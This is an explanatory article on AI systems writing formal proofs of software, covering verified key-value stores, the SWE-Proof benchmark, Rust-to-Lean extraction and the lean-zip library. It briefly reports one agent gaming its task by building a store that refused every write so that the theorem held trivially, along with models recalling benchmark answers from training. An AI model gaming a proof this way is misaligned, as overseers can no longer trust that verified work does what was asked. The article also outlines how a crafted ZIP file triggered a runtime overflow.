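| A client never sees data go back in time | 1,063 | 7 | $102 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Causal consistency, existing specification | 3,037 | 10 | $148 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Causal consistency, new specification | 3,807 | 11 | $155 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
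| Causal consistency for chosen topics | 3,924 | 10 | $136 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

The specification came from Chapar, an earlier verified store whose proof took experts 9 to 12 months. The new system's first design kept all of a machine's data in one large object, and the proof stalled because it had to cover every key and message at once. The system then gave each key its own small table, which divided the proof into manageable cases. The speed is impressive, but Chapar's developers also had to work out the specification, and a model may have learned from their published proof.

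The experiments also suggest that the proofs improved the code. For four of the guarantees, Agarwal and colleagues had Codex write 100 programs without proofs and choose the best. When Codex was given the formal specification, only one of its four choices could be verified, and two failed a single demanding test. None could be verified when it was given a description in English instead.

One agent produced a store that refused every write, which made the theorem trivially true. The researchers now use a script to check for several such tricks before the system accepts a proof. The specifications leave out much of what a production store has to do, such as recovering from a fault or adding a machine while running.

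### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

AI systems have become very good at formal mathematics, and the skill seems to carry over to software when the statements to be proved are short and self-contained. EasyProver is a good test because it uses the same general-purpose model, with no extra training, for both. It proved 669 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. On software, it settled all of Verina and 597 of 600 verification conditions from a benchmark of industrial code.

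EasyProver's success rate on actual Rust code was much lower. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI agent write Rust solutions to programming-contest problems, translated them into Lean with a tool called Aeneas, and kept the 2,045 programs whose Rust and Lean versions gave matching results on the tests. Another agent wrote statements about these programs. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement and proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7%. Its success rate on true statements may be higher, because the researchers deliberately asked for some false ones, which can't be proved.

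The translated programs contain details that a mathematician would leave out. Consider the summing loop again, this time in Rust with 32-bit numbers:

- Every addition might overflow, so the Lean version returns either a number or a failure. The proof has to show that no failure occurs, which requires a limit on the size of the inputs.
- The loop becomes a function that returns either "stop" or the values for the next pass, and the proof needs an invariant for it.
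- If the program also changed an array, the Lean version would build a new array each time. The proof would have to show that its length and all the other elements stayed the same.

None of this is deep, but there is a lot of it, and most of it depends on how someone happened to write the code. What is hard for a model can also differ from what is hard for a person. In the CertiRocq project, the file that Paraskevopoulou considered simplest caused some of the worst trouble. Claude Code copied the corresponding file from the template and tried to fix the errors one at a time, which took 132 compilations for 864 lines.

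Models also have fewer examples of proofs about code to learn from. Lean's mathematical library contains hundreds of thousands of theorems, while Tan notes that the body of verified code is far smaller. A proof about a real project may rely on definitions and lemmas that exist only in that project, so the model has to find them first. Claude Code repeatedly re-proved lemmas that CertiRocq already contained because it had not found them.

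The long proofs show that AI systems can overcome these obstacles, but the conditions were favorable. For CertiRocq, the system had a finished proof to imitate, and for the key-value stores, it could choose its own data layout. A system patching ordinary code that nobody has verified before usually has neither advantage.

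## Experiments with proofs for real bug fixes

A fix in an ordinary project usually depends on a large amount of unverified code, and a bug report is often the only description of the right behavior. Ma and colleagues built SWE-Proof to test whether formal proofs can work under these conditions. It covers the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half concern Django, a web framework. For each issue, SWE-Proof contains a specification, an implementation that provably meets it, and a Python patch. Ma and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 resolve the issues with and without the specifications.

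In SWE-bench Verified, an AI system receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. Its patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes all the hidden tests, some of which fail on the old code and the rest of which already pass. Most of the original fixes are small, with a median of four lines added and two removed.

### A histogram that runs off the plot

In one issue, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib reported that with the setting `histtype='step'`, the density axis did not stretch to fit the whole histogram. Matplotlib was computing the plot's bounds from a simplified outline that left out some of the points, and the fix is to compute them from every point.

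The specification describes a function that takes a list of points and returns the smallest and largest x and y values, or nothing if the list is empty. For a non-empty list, it requires that:

- every point lies within the four bounds
- each bound is a coordinate of at least one point

Suppose the points are (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), and the simplified outline omits (1, 5). The old code would set the upper bound for y to 1, which violates the first condition. An upper bound of 100 would meet the first condition but violate the second. Only 5 meets both conditions, so this specification allows exactly one answer, unlike the postcondition for the midpoint.

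The fix gets its points from another function, which the Lean version calls `sampledVertices`. The patch does not change this function, so Ma and colleagues do not verify it. They use a callee axiom instead, which is an unproved assumption about a function that the patch calls but leaves alone:

for every list `verts`, `sampledVertices verts false` = `verts`

The value `false` turns simplification off. The axiom assumes that the function then returns all the points in their original order.

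The Lean implementation calls `sampledVertices` with `false` and uses the first point as the starting value for all four bounds. It then goes through the remaining points and, whenever one lies outside a bound, moves that bound to the point.

To prove this correct, one first uses the axiom to replace the result of `sampledVertices` with `verts`. The loop then needs the invariant that the bounds contain every point processed so far and that each bound is a coordinate of one of those points. This is true after the first point. Each later point either leaves a bound unchanged or moves it outward to that point's coordinate, so the invariant remains true. After the last point, the invariant implies the two conditions in the specification.

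Matplotlib is written in Python, so a Lean program can't fix it. SWE-Proof therefore includes a Python patch that makes the same change in the real project. It also includes a Lean version of the faulty code, which must fail to verify.

### How the pipeline builds and checks an instance

Nobody wrote these 500 sets of specifications and proofs by hand. They come from a pipeline called BenchProofer, in which language models do most of the work:

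1. An agent reads the issue, the correct patch, the old code and the hidden tests, and writes a specification. It asks whether code could meet the specification and still fail one of the tests. If so, the specification is too weak.
2. The agent translates the fixed code and the old code into the verifier's language. The fixed code must verify and the old code must not.
3. Where the proof depends on an unchanged function, the agent either models that function or writes an axiom for it.
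4. Other agents, which do not receive the correct patch, try to break the result. If one succeeds, the instance goes back for revision.

Ma and colleagues repeated this for three verifiers. Nagini checks annotated Python, and Velvet checks a small imperative language inside Lean. Both use an SMT solver. The third is Lean alone, with proofs written by an AI agent. The pipeline also produced requirements in structured English for every issue, so that the researchers could compare them with the formal specifications.

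An instance has to pass thirteen checks, including these:

| Check | What it can catch |
| --- | --- |
| Try to verify the old code | A specification that misses the reported bug |
| Change one operator at a time in the fixed code | A specification that overlooks small errors |
| Try to verify other programs, some correct and some not | A specification that is too strong or too weak |
| Run the modeled function and the real one on the same inputs | A model that behaves differently from the project's code |
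| Run an unchanged function and compare the results with its axiom | A false axiom |
| Try to work out the fix from the specification | A specification that gives away the answer |

The verifiers rejected 99.2% of 25,457 programs with a changed operator and gave the expected verdict on all 23,482 other test programs. About 188 million comparisons between the models and the real code found no disagreement. These totals include a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An instance that failed went back for revision until it passed or the researchers gave up on it, so these figures do not measure how often the pipeline gets a specification right on the first attempt.

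### Assumptions about unchanged code

Verifying everything a fix calls could mean verifying a database driver or an array library. A callee axiom, which is an unproved assumption about how a called function behaves, avoids this, but the proof then relies on the axiom being true. BenchProofer tests each axiom by running the real function on random and chosen inputs to look for a result that contradicts it. It also tries to complete the main proof using the axiom, and if it can't, the axiom may be too weak.

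An axiom can specify less than the function guarantees, and often should. In one Django issue, deleting a single object removed its row from the database but left the object's identifier in memory. In the Nagini version, the axiom for the function that removes the row specifies that the function returns the number of rows it removed, that this number is not negative, and that the object in memory stays the same. The axiom also allows the database to reject the deletion, without specifying when. If it did, an implementation could test for that condition, behave differently in that case, and still verify.

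An axiom must also not describe code that the patch changes. Otherwise it could assume that the bug is already fixed.

The number of axioms a proof needs depends on the verifier. Across the 500 issues, the Nagini versions use 264 axioms, the Velvet versions 80 and the Lean versions 3. For the Django issue, the Velvet version takes the number of removed rows as an input, without specifying where it comes from. The Lean theorem goes further by covering every possible version of an unchanged function that the Django code calls to decide whether an object qualifies for quick deletion. Where this works, it is better than an axiom because nothing has to be assumed.

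For 350 of the issues, no verifier needed an axiom. For the others, BenchProofer never found a real function that violated an axiom in the final set. Testing can miss rare exceptions, though, and any proof that used a violated axiom would be wrong about the real program.

### From an accepted proof to a working patch

Ma and colleagues claim that verification implies resolution. More precisely, if an implementation meets the specification under the axioms, and a Python patch is equivalent to that implementation, then the patch passes the hidden tests. They acknowledge that this claim is not itself a proof. It depends on three connections that no verifier can check:

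| Connection | In the Matplotlib example | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the request to the specification | Do tight bounds fix what the user reported? | The hidden tests, sample programs and language-model auditors |
| From the axiom to the unchanged function | Does `sampledVertices` return every point when simplification is off? | Runs of the real function |
| From the verified implementation to the Python patch | Does the Python code do what the Lean loop does? | Runs of both on the same inputs, and an audit of each step |

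For the last connection, the pipeline can run the Nagini implementation directly because it is already Python. For Velvet and Lean, an AI agent first translates the implementation into Python, and the comparison uses this translation. Ma and colleagues consider the translation the weakest link. If it contains an error, the comparison may be weak evidence about the verified code.

The Matplotlib model also represents coordinates as exact fractions, while Python uses floating-point numbers. Rounding is harmless because the loop only compares numbers. But floating-point numbers include a "not a number" value that fractions lack, so the proof doesn't cover a point with such a coordinate.

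Ma and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that verified compilers and operating systems also depend on stated assumptions. But a compiler's assumptions are largely the same for every program it compiles, so experts can examine them once. A patch may have its own axioms and translation, which someone has to examine each time.

### What the specifications did for the agent

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the 500 issues without help. The other settings gave it more information, a verifier, or both:

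| What the agent had, besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved, by hidden tests |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| Those names and a verifier, with its own specification | 89.8–92.4% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |

Ranges in the table cover the three verifiers. With a correct specification, the agent resolved 95.1% on average. Part of the gain came from the specification also revealing where to make the change. The specification and the verifier together added 6.9 points compared with the names alone.

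The agent did not benefit from writing its own specification when it had only the issue and the code. Proving was not the obstacle, since the success rate changed by at most 1.6 points when Ma and colleagues also required a verified implementation that matched the patch.

They conclude that self-written specifications don't help, but their results are less clear when the agent knows where to make the change. In that setting, it resolved 1.6 to 4.2 points more issues with its own specification and a verifier than with the function names alone. The three results in that range each come from a single run, so some of the difference may be chance. Knowing which functions matter may also make it easier to write a useful specification.

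The same setting shows that a proof may be weak evidence of a correct patch. The agent submitted a verified implementation for each of the 500 issues, but between 38 and 51 of its patches failed the hidden tests, depending on the verifier. Since the implementations met their specifications, the failures came from errors in the specifications, mismatches between the patches and the implementations, or errors in the tests.

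### What self-written specifications leave out

To examine the specifications by themselves, Ma and colleagues had the agent write a specification and a verified implementation for each issue, but no patch. Three language-model auditors then checked the specifications for faults. On average, 56% passed, with rates ranging from 46.0% for Nagini to 61.4% for Lean.

The most common fault, affecting 42.5% of the specifications, was a coverage failure, in which the specification leaves part of the required behavior unmodeled. For example, if a bug affects both saving and loading a file, a specification could describe saving perfectly but omit loading, and the proof would succeed even if loading were still broken. The auditors judged 13.1% of the specifications too strong, and most of these also had a coverage failure. Few specifications had false axioms, preconditions that excluded legitimate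 inputs, or postconditions too weak for the functions they described.

A verifier can't detect a coverage failure, because everything in the specification may be right. Mutating the code doesn't help much either if the missing function isn't in the model. Someone has to compare the specification with the whole request and with the parts of the project that the request affects.

Even the reference specifications differ in what they cover. Under the English requirements for the Django issue about deleted objects, the fix must work when an object's identifier has a different name, and clearing the identifier must not cause another database query. All three formal specifications omit both requirements, yet they passed the audit. Whether an omission counts as a coverage failure is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

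Some evidence suggests that the auditors' judgments are meaningful. When a stronger model repeated the audit, its three separate votes agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could still be wrong, since the same model may repeat the same mistake. The verdicts were also related to the results of the hidden tests, which is stronger evidence because the auditors never saw those tests. When the agent wrote both a specification and a patch, the specification failed the audit in 92.3% of cases where the patch failed the tests and in 50.5% of cases where it passed.

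This does not show that better specifications lead to better patches, because a vague or difficult issue could make both worse. It also means that about half of the patches that passed came with an inadequate specification. In about three quarters of the runs in which the agent had to deliver both a patch and a Nagini proof, it edited the project before Nagini had verified anything, so in many cases the proof may have come too late to guide the patch.

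### Were the passing patches wrong?

Ma and colleagues also searched for faults in the patches that had passed the hidden tests without any help. An AI auditor tried to write a new test that the correct patch would pass and the agent's patch would fail. A program then ran each proposed test on both patches.

They report that the search overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the drop in the share of all 500 issues, from 85.0% before the search to 58.2% after it. Of the 425 patches that passed the hidden tests, 291 survived the search and 134 did not, so the search overturned 31.5% of the passing patches.

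The paper is inconsistent about this experiment. According to one appendix, nobody had run the search on the unaided patches, but the results include that search for all 500 issues. The same appendix reports 122 violations (29.0%) from a similar search on 421 patches that the agent had written together with English requirements, while the main results for those patches imply 135 (32.1%).

A difference from the correct patch is evidence of an error but doesn't prove one, because an issue may allow several behaviors and the original developers had to choose one. The auditor was supposed to discard tests for behavior the task did not require, but that again depends on a language model's judgment. The count could also be too low, since the auditor may have missed some faults and an inconclusive search counted as a pass.

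The comparison between formal and English specifications has a more serious problem. With the English requirements, the agent resolved 97.8% of the issues, more than with any formal specification. After a search for differences from the correct patch, that rate fell to 80.0%, while the average for the formal specifications fell from 95.1% to 94.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications make up for what the tests miss.

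However, the stricter scoring differed between the two groups. In the formal group, the agent's implementation had to verify, and at least two of three language-model judges had to agree that it matched the Python patch. The judges accepted 99.3% of the pairs they were given. Patches in the other group had to survive a search for differences. Verification is a stronger check than a search, but it covers only the agent's implementation, while the search ran the actual patch. A fair comparison would require running the same search on both groups.

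### Flawed tests and remembered answers

The hidden tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had released the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

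| Fault | Problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | The tests for a Pylint issue import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions |
| The tests check for something nobody requested | 26 | A SymPy issue describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 7 | |

OpenAI considered 82 of the 500 issues extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. With a correct Lean specification, Opus 4.8 failed on only 24 of the 500, so it resolved at least 58 of those 82. If the issue text did not contain enough information, the agent probably got some of it from the specification or remembered it from training.

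Both explanations are plausible. The agent that wrote the specifications had seen the correct patch and the hidden tests, and it aimed for a specification that would rule out any code failing those tests. BenchProofer tries to keep the fix out of the specification, but this is impossible for some issues. In one scikit-learn issue, the user suggested limiting certain thresholds to at most 1, but the correct patch adds infinity as the first threshold. The tests require this, so a specification that agrees with them has to mention infinity.

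Ma and colleagues made such exceptions for 17 issues with Nagini, 37 with Velvet and 11 with Lean. The Lean exceptions cannot explain the whole benefit, because the agent resolved 35 more issues with the specification than with only the names of the functions and files. But when a request is vague, a specification based on one reading of it gives the agent information that a real user has not yet supplied. The 95% therefore applies to cases where someone has already decided what the patch should do.

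The unaided score of 85.0% may also overstate how well the model would do on new bugs, because it may remember some of the tasks from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a correct patch or exact details of an issue for some of the tasks. It did not test Opus 4.8, but there is little reason to expect a later model to have seen less of this public material. Formal verification does not remove this problem, because a remembered patch can also meet a specification.

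### Larger patches

To see whether the method works on larger changes, Ma and colleagues applied it to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The correct patches there average 146 lines and nine functions, compared with 14 lines and two functions in SWE-bench Verified. BenchProofer built instances that passed every check with all three verifiers for 242 tasks. Two more worked with some verifiers but not others. The remaining 22 failed with all three. These are the patches mentioned earlier, whose tests check something other than the values that the code computes:

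| What the patch changed | Tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names or locations | 16 | In the web browser qutebrowser, `buffer` became `tab_select` |
| The way to call a function | 2 | A function in Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, lost its `job_path` parameter |
| Internal data structures | 2 | In Open Library, a list became a tuple with the same contents |
| Side effects | 2 | An Ansible worker process stopped accepting a handle for standard input |

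Two verifiers had at first accepted one of these tasks. Their models of the old code produced values that the real code never produces, so the proofs described a bug that did not exist. The researchers found the error and withdrew both instances, but the error shows that a wrong model can pass the checks.

On the 242 tasks, Opus 4.8 got much less out of the formal specifications:

| What the agent had, besides the issue and the code | Tasks resolved, by hidden tests |
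| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61.2% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 49.2–50.8% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 61.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 55.8–59.9% |
| Correct requirements in English | 73.1% |

A correct formal specification no longer helped, and having to write one lowered the agent's score by more than ten points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification drew the agent's attention to the central part of the change and away from the rest. That would fit the specifications' narrow coverage. The Nagini specifications modeled slightly fewer functions per task than in SWE-bench Verified (1.22 instead of 1.41), although the patches were about ten times as long. The English requirements tend to cover more of the expected behavior, and on larger patches that may matter more than being formal, at least for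 passing the tests.

Here, the search for hidden faults overturned about 106 of the 148 passing patches, leaving only 17.4% of the tasks counted as resolved. Tests can miss more in a larger patch, but a larger patch can also differ harmlessly from the original in more ways.

OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier advice to use the benchmark. For only 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault that human reviewers named most often was tests that check too little. The reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they may have missed others. Still, the gap between 9.4% of tasks and 72% of passing patches suggests that some of the differences in the SWE-Proof audit were not errors.

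### Programmers with a prover

Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, studied programmers who used a verifier to check their own repairs, whereas no person helped fix the bugs in the experiments described above. They randomly split 29 volunteers into two groups. Both used AutoProof, a solver-based verifier for the programming language Eiffel, and one group could also ask GPT-4o mini for help. Four people in the AI group did not take part, which left 10 with AI and 15 without.

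Participants had up to two hours to work on nine faulty programs, which already contained preconditions and postconditions. One function was supposed to return the absolute value of a number but returned negative numbers unchanged. In another program, the fault was in the specification. The program modeled a clock whose hour always had to be below 24, but the precondition for setting the hour allowed 24. The verifier reported a failure, and the right repair was to change the precondition.

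Overall, the programmers without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task, finding the first occurrence of a value in a sorted array. Novices and people with long experience in Eiffel seemed to benefit from the model, but the groups were too small to be sure.

Huang and colleagues watched about 50 hours of recordings to find out what went wrong. Often the model suggested a plausible repair, the verifier rejected it, and the programmer kept trying small variations of a bad idea. Participants sent an average of 2.8 prompts for a task they solved and 3.6 for one they didn't. Experienced programmers sent an average of 4.9 prompts overall, compared with 25 for the others. Code pasted from the model ended up in a final solution only once.

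The most successful participants gave the model both the code and the verifier's output, then judged its suggestions themselves. Coding agents now collect the code and output automatically, but fewer than half of the prompts in the study included any tool output. The model was also small and could not run the verifier, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. Huang and colleagues did not attempt a detailed statistical analysis because they had only 25 participants. The specifications already existed, so the study did not test writing them, which was the hardest part of SWE-Proof for Opus 4.8.

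### Model checking and security patches

Huang and colleagues also describe an early repair system by Tihanyi and colleagues (2023), which combined a language model with a bounded model checker. A bounded model checker examines every run of a program up to a set limit, such as a maximum number of loop passes. When the checker found a vulnerability, it produced a run that triggered the fault. The language model used that run to write a repair, and the checker then examined the repaired program.

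Within the limit, this gives a guarantee for all inputs, but only against the faults the checker can detect. A repair that removed a useful feature along with the vulnerability could still pass.

Security patches are a natural use for stronger proofs, because attackers look for the cases that a repair has missed. *VulnRepairEval* (2025), which tests AI-written repairs against exploits, gives several examples of incomplete fixes in widely used Python software. After developers patched a vulnerability in PyYAML, a library for reading configuration files, attackers could still make the library run their code. Django and the image library Pillow have also had incomplete security fixes.

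Not all newer repair systems use proofs. To check a patch, the agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, then replays the input that caused the original crash, and finally runs the project's existing tests. The agent stops at the first patch that passes all three steps, or after 150 turns. A patch could pass and still leave another way to trigger the fault behind the original crash.

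## The gap between what is proved and what runs

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical description of it. In SWE-Proof, the description was in the verifier's language and the patch was in Python, so an error in translating between them could mean that the proof doesn't apply to the patch. Even if the translation is correct, what the computer does also depends on the software that turns the Python code into machine instructions, allocates its memory and reads its files, and on the processor carrying out those instructions correctly.

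### From the proof to the processor

Suppose someone has proved that a binary search never reads outside its array. Every link in this table has to hold before the running program has that property:

| Link | Example of an error | Effect on the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation of the source code into logic | The verifier treats 32-bit integers as unbounded | The old midpoint line passes, although it can overflow |
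| Callee axioms | The proof assumes that `length` returns the number of elements, but it returns one more | The search can read past the end of the array |
| Compiler | The compiler emits the wrong comparison instruction | The search discards the wrong half |
| Runtime (support code that the program needs while running) | The runtime reserves less memory than the array needs | The search reads memory that belongs to something else |
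| Operating system | Another program can write to the same memory | `lo` changes between two lines of code |
| Hardware | A bit in memory flips | The search goes to the wrong address |

A proof checker would not detect any of these errors, because the proof itself is valid. A false axiom about a callee affects only the proofs that use it, while a compiler or runtime error can affect every program that uses that compiler or runtime. But thousands of people use the same compiler and may run into its faults, whereas an axiom written for one patch may never be reviewed again.

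Necula and Lee's packet filter proofs were about machine code, so they did not depend on a compiler being correct. AI-written proofs are usually about source code or a model of it, so whether they hold for the running program depends on every step from what was proved to what runs, including compilation.

### Three ways to connect a proof to source code

One way to close the gap at the first link is to write the program in the verifier's own language, such as Lean or Dafny, so that the proof and the compiler start from the same text. The essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends this because it leaves no room for a translation error.

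Most existing software is not written in a proof language such as Lean, and a replacement written in one may be slow. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes writing a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean. Language models proved several properties of its decoding tables in about 20 minutes, including that a decoding step always leads to a valid table entry. They had to change the code that builds the tables, because its imperative style made the proofs harder. The finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

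Another way is to annotate code in the production language directly, as SPARK does for Ada and Verus does for Rust. Programmers keep their language and compiler, but the verifier must model that language correctly and usually supports only part of it. Code outside that part goes behind an interface with a contract. The verifier checks that callers respect the contract but assumes that the code behind the interface does too.

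The last way is to extract a model. A translator reads the production code and generates an equivalent program in Lean or Rocq, and people or AI systems prove theorems about that program. The production code stays unchanged, and the proof can use a proof assistant's mathematical libraries, but the translator becomes part of the trusted base.

### Extracting Lean from Rust

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, tried extraction on cryptographic Rust code from two projects, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. RISC Zero is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly. Plonky3 supplies the arithmetic for systems of this kind. Their pipeline has four stages:

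1. A tool called Charon converts the Rust code to an intermediate form, and another called Aeneas turns that into Lean functions. Each function returns either a normal result, a failure where Rust would panic, or a marker for running forever. Some targets use Hax instead, which translates annotated Rust.
2. A person writes the specification, sometimes using definitions from existing Lean libraries for cryptography and polynomials.
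3. People write the proof with the help of two AI provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph.
4. Lean's kernel checks the proof.

The most substantial result concerns a function called `fold_step`. It performs one step of a procedure that repeatedly halves the size of a polynomial f, working with whole numbers modulo a prime p. Any polynomial splits into its even and odd powers:

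f(x) = e(x²) + x·o(x²)

For f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x², for example, e(y) = 5 + 2y and o(y) = 3. Folding f with a number β gives the smaller polynomial e(y) + β·o(y). The code knows only the two values lo = f(x) and hi = f(−x), but that is enough, since

- lo + hi = 2·e(x²)
- (lo − hi)/x = 2·o(x²)

and therefore (lo + hi + β·(lo − hi)/x)/2 = e(x²) + β·o(x²).

The extracted code computes the left side in 13 arithmetic operations on 64-bit integers. Klaus and colleagues proved that its result matches the definition of folding in a Lean library and that no operation overflows. The proof assumes that all inputs are below p and that p² is at most 2^64 − 1, so the product of two inputs fits in 64 bits.

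But Plonky3's production function is `fold_matrix`, not `fold_step`. `fold_matrix` works for many kinds of number, and Aeneas cannot extract code that general, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote its mathematical core by hand for 64-bit integers as `fold_step`. They describe the two functions as equivalent but report no proof, which leaves the kind of gap between verified and production code that extraction was supposed to remove. If they made a mistake in the rewrite, `fold_matrix` could be wrong even though the theorem holds for `fold_step`.

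Klaus and colleagues ran into other limits as well. Charon cannot access the code of external libraries, and the pipeline does not cover `unsafe` Rust, in which the compiler no longer guarantees memory safety. An independent analysis found that Hax can change the meaning of some Rust code when translating it, so the team used Hax only for simple functions with bounded loops. At first they couldn't build the tools together because each required a different version of Lean.

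The AI provers did a small part of the work. Aleph's two published proofs concern a function that computes how far to shrink the polynomial in one round. It returns the smallest of three numbers: a fixed cap, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the next input if there is one. Sizes are expressed as logarithms. If the current size is 10, the final size is 4, the cap is 3 and there is no further input, the distance to the final size is 6, so the function returns 3. Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the cap and that, when there is no further input, it never exceeds the distance to the final size. The proofs are short and sensible. For the cap, Aleph first proved a lemma that the smaller of two numbers is at most the second, then worked through the function's branches to apply it.

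A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems, but the polynomial would then never shrink. Klaus and colleagues stated four more theorems about the actual function. Their summary table lists all six as proved, but according to the text, these four still lack proofs. Another row lists only the extraction of some arithmetic code, with no theorem about it.

People wrote the specifications, found the loop invariants and chose the axioms for external code. They also had to guide the proof that `fold_step` matches the library's definition. Aleph's proofs date from February 2026, and EasyProver has since proved about half of a large sample of statements about Rust programs translated by Aeneas. Stronger provers will probably do more of the proof work, but they won't make `fold_matrix` extractable.

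The limits may matter less for other code. According to a presentation by Lean, Microsoft is using Aeneas to verify the Rust code in its cryptographic library SymCrypt as its engineers wrote it. Google's Anneal project is meant to cover `unsafe` Rust by letting developers attach Lean specifications to it. Where such code is too opaque to verify, developers can write axioms for it, but the proof then also depends on those axioms being true.

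### A compression library in Lean

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organization that develops Lean, took the other route and had Claude rewrite a C library in the verifier's language. The library was zlib, which compresses data in the DEFLATE format. ZIP files, PNG images and web traffic all use this format. The result is called lean-zip, and Claude produced it with little human guidance and no special training in theorem proving:

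1. Claude wrote a readable implementation in Lean.
2. The new version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated and proved theorems about it.
4. Claude began writing a faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. This work was still under way when *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* described the project.

The main theorem is that for any data smaller than 1 GiB (2^30 bytes) and any compression level,

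decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. Lean requires a recursive function to stop eventually, and one way to ensure this is to give the function a counter, or "fuel", that falls with every step. Claude picked a limit that kept the fuel from running out, and the essay suggests that a human engineer would have removed that limit. In the later version that Lean presents, the caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for all data that fits within it. This version is also more useful in practice, because a small malicious file can expand to an enormous size.

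In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, summed up the achievement on a slide as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The inputs in this theorem are data that a user wants to compress. The theorem does not cover files compressed by other programs, which a decompressor also has to read.

The theorem would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged, but then nothing would get smaller and the library couldn't read an ordinary ZIP file. Senjak (2018), who formalized DEFLATE in Coq (now Rocq), points out that there are many ways to compress the same data. For example, the format allows blocks of uncompressed data. If lean-zip's compressor never produced such a block, its decompressor could misread every one of them and the theorem would still be true.

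A theorem about other programs' files would have to look like this:

for every file s and all data d, if s encodes d in the DEFLATE format, then decompress(s) = d

The hard part is defining "encodes". Senjak wrote a formal definition, but nobody can prove that it agrees with a standard written in English, so Senjak tested it on a collection of sample files. The standard is also incomplete. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes gaps found while writing a decompressor from the document alone. Passing zlib's tests is some evidence, but not proof, that lean-zip reads other programs' files correctly.

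### 105 million test runs

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer gave Claude a set of fuzzing tools and the code of lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, since Claude might have given up early if it had known the code was verified. The programmer also removed the library's bindings to the original C version of zlib, so that only Lean code remained.

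Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. They covered compression and the extraction of several file types, and ran the code 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on known attacks against zlib. Neither the fuzzers nor the files exposed a memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

This result is impressive for a compression library, but the round-trip theorem probably explains little of it. The theorem guarantees that decompressing compressed data returns the original, whereas fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory errors. Any memory-safe language, such as Java, would rule out most of those errors without a proof. The experiment therefore tested Lean as a programming language more than it tested the theorem.

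Claude did find two faults in the code around the verified functions. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n bytes plus 24 for its own records. A ZIP file can claim that its contents take up 2^64 − 1 bytes, and then

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23

which wraps around to 23 in 64-bit arithmetic. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, so data from the file can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger this. It is the same mistake as in the old midpoint line.

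The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time and any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of a read. Version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed it by checking the arithmetic and stopping with an out-of-memory error if the check fails (Lean, 2026). The theorem about lean-zip remained true throughout, because the fault was in the runtime, which runs compiled programs. A fault in the kernel, by contrast, can make Lean accept a false theorem. Openwall (2026) describes one that a user reported to Lean's developers in July.

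The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It takes the size of the contents from the file and requests that much memory without checking whether the file is that long. A tiny file with the size of its contents recorded as several exabytes therefore crashes the program, and an attacker could use this to take down a service. The ordinary `unzip` program does check the size. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip. The article first describes all the code under test as verified and only later explains that the archive reader had no theorems, which shows how easily a whole library can be called verified when only part of it is.

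The README of kim-em's *lean-zip* describes another weakness that a round-trip theorem cannot address. When the library extracts an archive, it creates a directory and then writes files into it. Between these steps, another user of the same computer could replace the directory with a link to somewhere else. Preventing this requires operating-system functions that Lean's standard library does not provide.

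kirancodes.me compares these results with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs. They found no bugs in the verified optimizations of the CompCert compiler, but they did find some in its unverified front end. In both cases, the proofs held up and the errors were in the code next to them.

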